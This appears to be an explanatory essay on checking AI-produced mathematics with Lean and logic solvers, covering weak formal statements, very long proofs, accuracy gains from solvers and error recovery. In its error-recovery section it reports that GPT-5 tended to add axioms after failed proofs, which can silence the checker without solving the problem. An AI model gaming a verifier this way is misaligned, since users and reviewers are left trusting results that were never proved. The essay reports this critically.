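A wrong statement can look convincing. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n ≥ 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it, because it is false.

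A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. For example, suppose a developer proves that a sorting program's output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that condition. The theorem must also state that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, and the committee found a statement that was too weak. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that the pure quantum version of the theory exists mathematically in four dimensions. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements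 matched those used in physics and mathematics.

In their report of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal test was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, a fault that no proof checker could detect.

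This review took weeks, while the one for the Riemann hypothesis took only a day, probably in part because Mathlib already contained a trusted statement of it. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, Xena Project counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, most of them in a library written by AI. According to Xena Project, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

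Sometimes the formal theorem is not the announced one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release a few days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026), when nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar dispute over OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

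### Interpretability: valid but very long proofs

A Lean proof passes the fidelity test by design, because the proof that people can inspect is the one the kernel checked. Users therefore don't have to believe the model's description of how it found the result. In *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)*, Akiyama (2026) relies on this for a proof that language models largely worked out, basing the claim of correctness on proof checking, "not on a model's account of its reasoning".

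People may not be able to use the derivation. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17,374,215 lines, and Alpöge released no full paper, partly because he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics. A 265-page guide for human readers soon followed, but it assumes thirteen statements without proving them. Fukui concludes that mathematicians had certified the proof but not yet absorbed it.

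Experts have trouble understanding other AI proofs as well. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an OpenAI proof that extends Yuen's 2016 theorem. Yuen presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. Yuen also found OpenAI's document about the reasoning "interesting but opaque".

Proofs can become easier to read, though. Five days after the Riemann release, a rewritten version had 112,827 lines, about 1/150 as many as the original. A checker makes such rewriting much safer because it shows at once whether the shorter version still proves the same theorem. Solver programs for everyday problems are far shorter than these proofs. In the bookshelf puzzle, for example, anyone who learns the notation can check the two conditions against the text.

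### Unfamiliar problems: new theorems and unchecked answers

Ishay and Lee's results support the expectation that symbols help with larger problems. On logic-grid puzzles of up to 12 × 12, adding a solver raised average accuracy from 24.2% to 71.3%. On the largest puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. Larger puzzles gave the model more clues to translate, but the solver took over the search, which grows much faster than the list of clues.

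Proofs of open problems are even stronger evidence of success on unfamiliar tasks, since complete solutions cannot have been in the training data. But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release contained results for only 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model attempted, or 9%. A checker lets the developers discard failed proofs, so the accepted ones can be highly reliable even if the model usually fails.

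Without a checker, that reliability is not guaranteed. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer found non-trivial mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. The 11 papers were not a random sample, and a mistake in a paper doesn't necessarily make its theorem false. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the model's unchecked proofs are reliable just because its checked ones are.

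Outside mathematics, it is often unclear what the formal statement should be. A contract may require "reasonable notice", and no solver can determine how many days that is. In its legal tests, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models reasoning in a formal style did better without a solver than with one, but it warns that the better results may come with a loss of faithfulness.

A logically valid conclusion can still mislead readers. If all the patients in a trial recovered, it follows that some of them did, but most people who read "some patients recovered" will infer that others did not. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that fact-checking systems based on formal logic will systematically miss misleading claims of this kind. It recommends using language models to check how people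 are likely to understand such conclusions.

### Small data: few examples after a great deal of pretraining

Ishay and Lee gave their models no worked examples of the tasks, so the system learned from no data if only such examples are counted. They think the models can write the logic language because the models' pretraining data probably contained enough code in it. The system also received a guide to the language, about 2,600 tokens long.

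The guide's effect shows how much models' starting knowledge can differ. On one set of logic-grid puzzles, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 38% to 84%, while o4-mini scored 97% without the guide and 95% with it. Counting task examples would not capture this difference, because the count would be zero in all four cases.

Test problems may also have appeared in the pretraining data. Ishay and Lee raise this possibility for the test of conflicting rules, which came out in 2023, before the models' training ended. If the pretraining data did include the problems, the scores would be poor evidence of how many examples the models need.

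Comparing the same model with and without a solver at least keeps pretraining equal. Such comparisons are good evidence that the solver improves accuracy, but not that it reduces the amount of data needed. To test that, an evaluator could write new problems in an invented notation and compare the two versions' learning curves.

### Error recovery: strong for proofs, weaker for translations

Error recovery is the best supported of the four properties in this design. A proof checker identifies the step that fails, and the model can revise its proof until the checker accepts all of it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents under human supervision formalised a result in quantum complexity theory, writing 126,367 lines of Lean in 63 days. The work also corrected conditions and error bounds in the published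 proof, so formalisation can repair people's mistakes as well as a model's.

A checker can also locate an error that nobody can yet repair. Fukui, a psychiatrist, tried to formalise a proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. To formalise the last step, Fukui had to state separately a claim that the manuscript had passed over without proving, and the proof remains incomplete.

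The evidence is weaker for solver loops, because Ishay and Lee mainly compare a model alone with a model that can revise its program several times. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. A fairer baseline would let the model revise its answer equally often without any message from the solver.

Error messages can also lead to harmful repairs. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 tended to add axioms after its earlier proofs had failed. On problems where it added axioms in only some runs, the runs with added axioms averaged 2.06 proof attempts, compared with 1.31 for the runs without them. Adding the conclusion as an axiom removes the error message without solving the problem. An evaluator should therefore list the axioms behind every accepted proof and check that each one corresponds to a premise.

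A fault-injection test can measure how well the whole process catches mistranslations. The evaluator could take 100 correct translations and insert one error into each, such as "some" for "all", a reversed "if–then" or a missing premise. Suppose the solver reports a conflict in 20 cases, and a person who compares the formulas with the original text finds 60 of the other 80 errors. The solver alone then catches 20% of the errors, and the two checks together catch 80%. The remaining 20 mistranslations would still reach the user with a formally valid answer.
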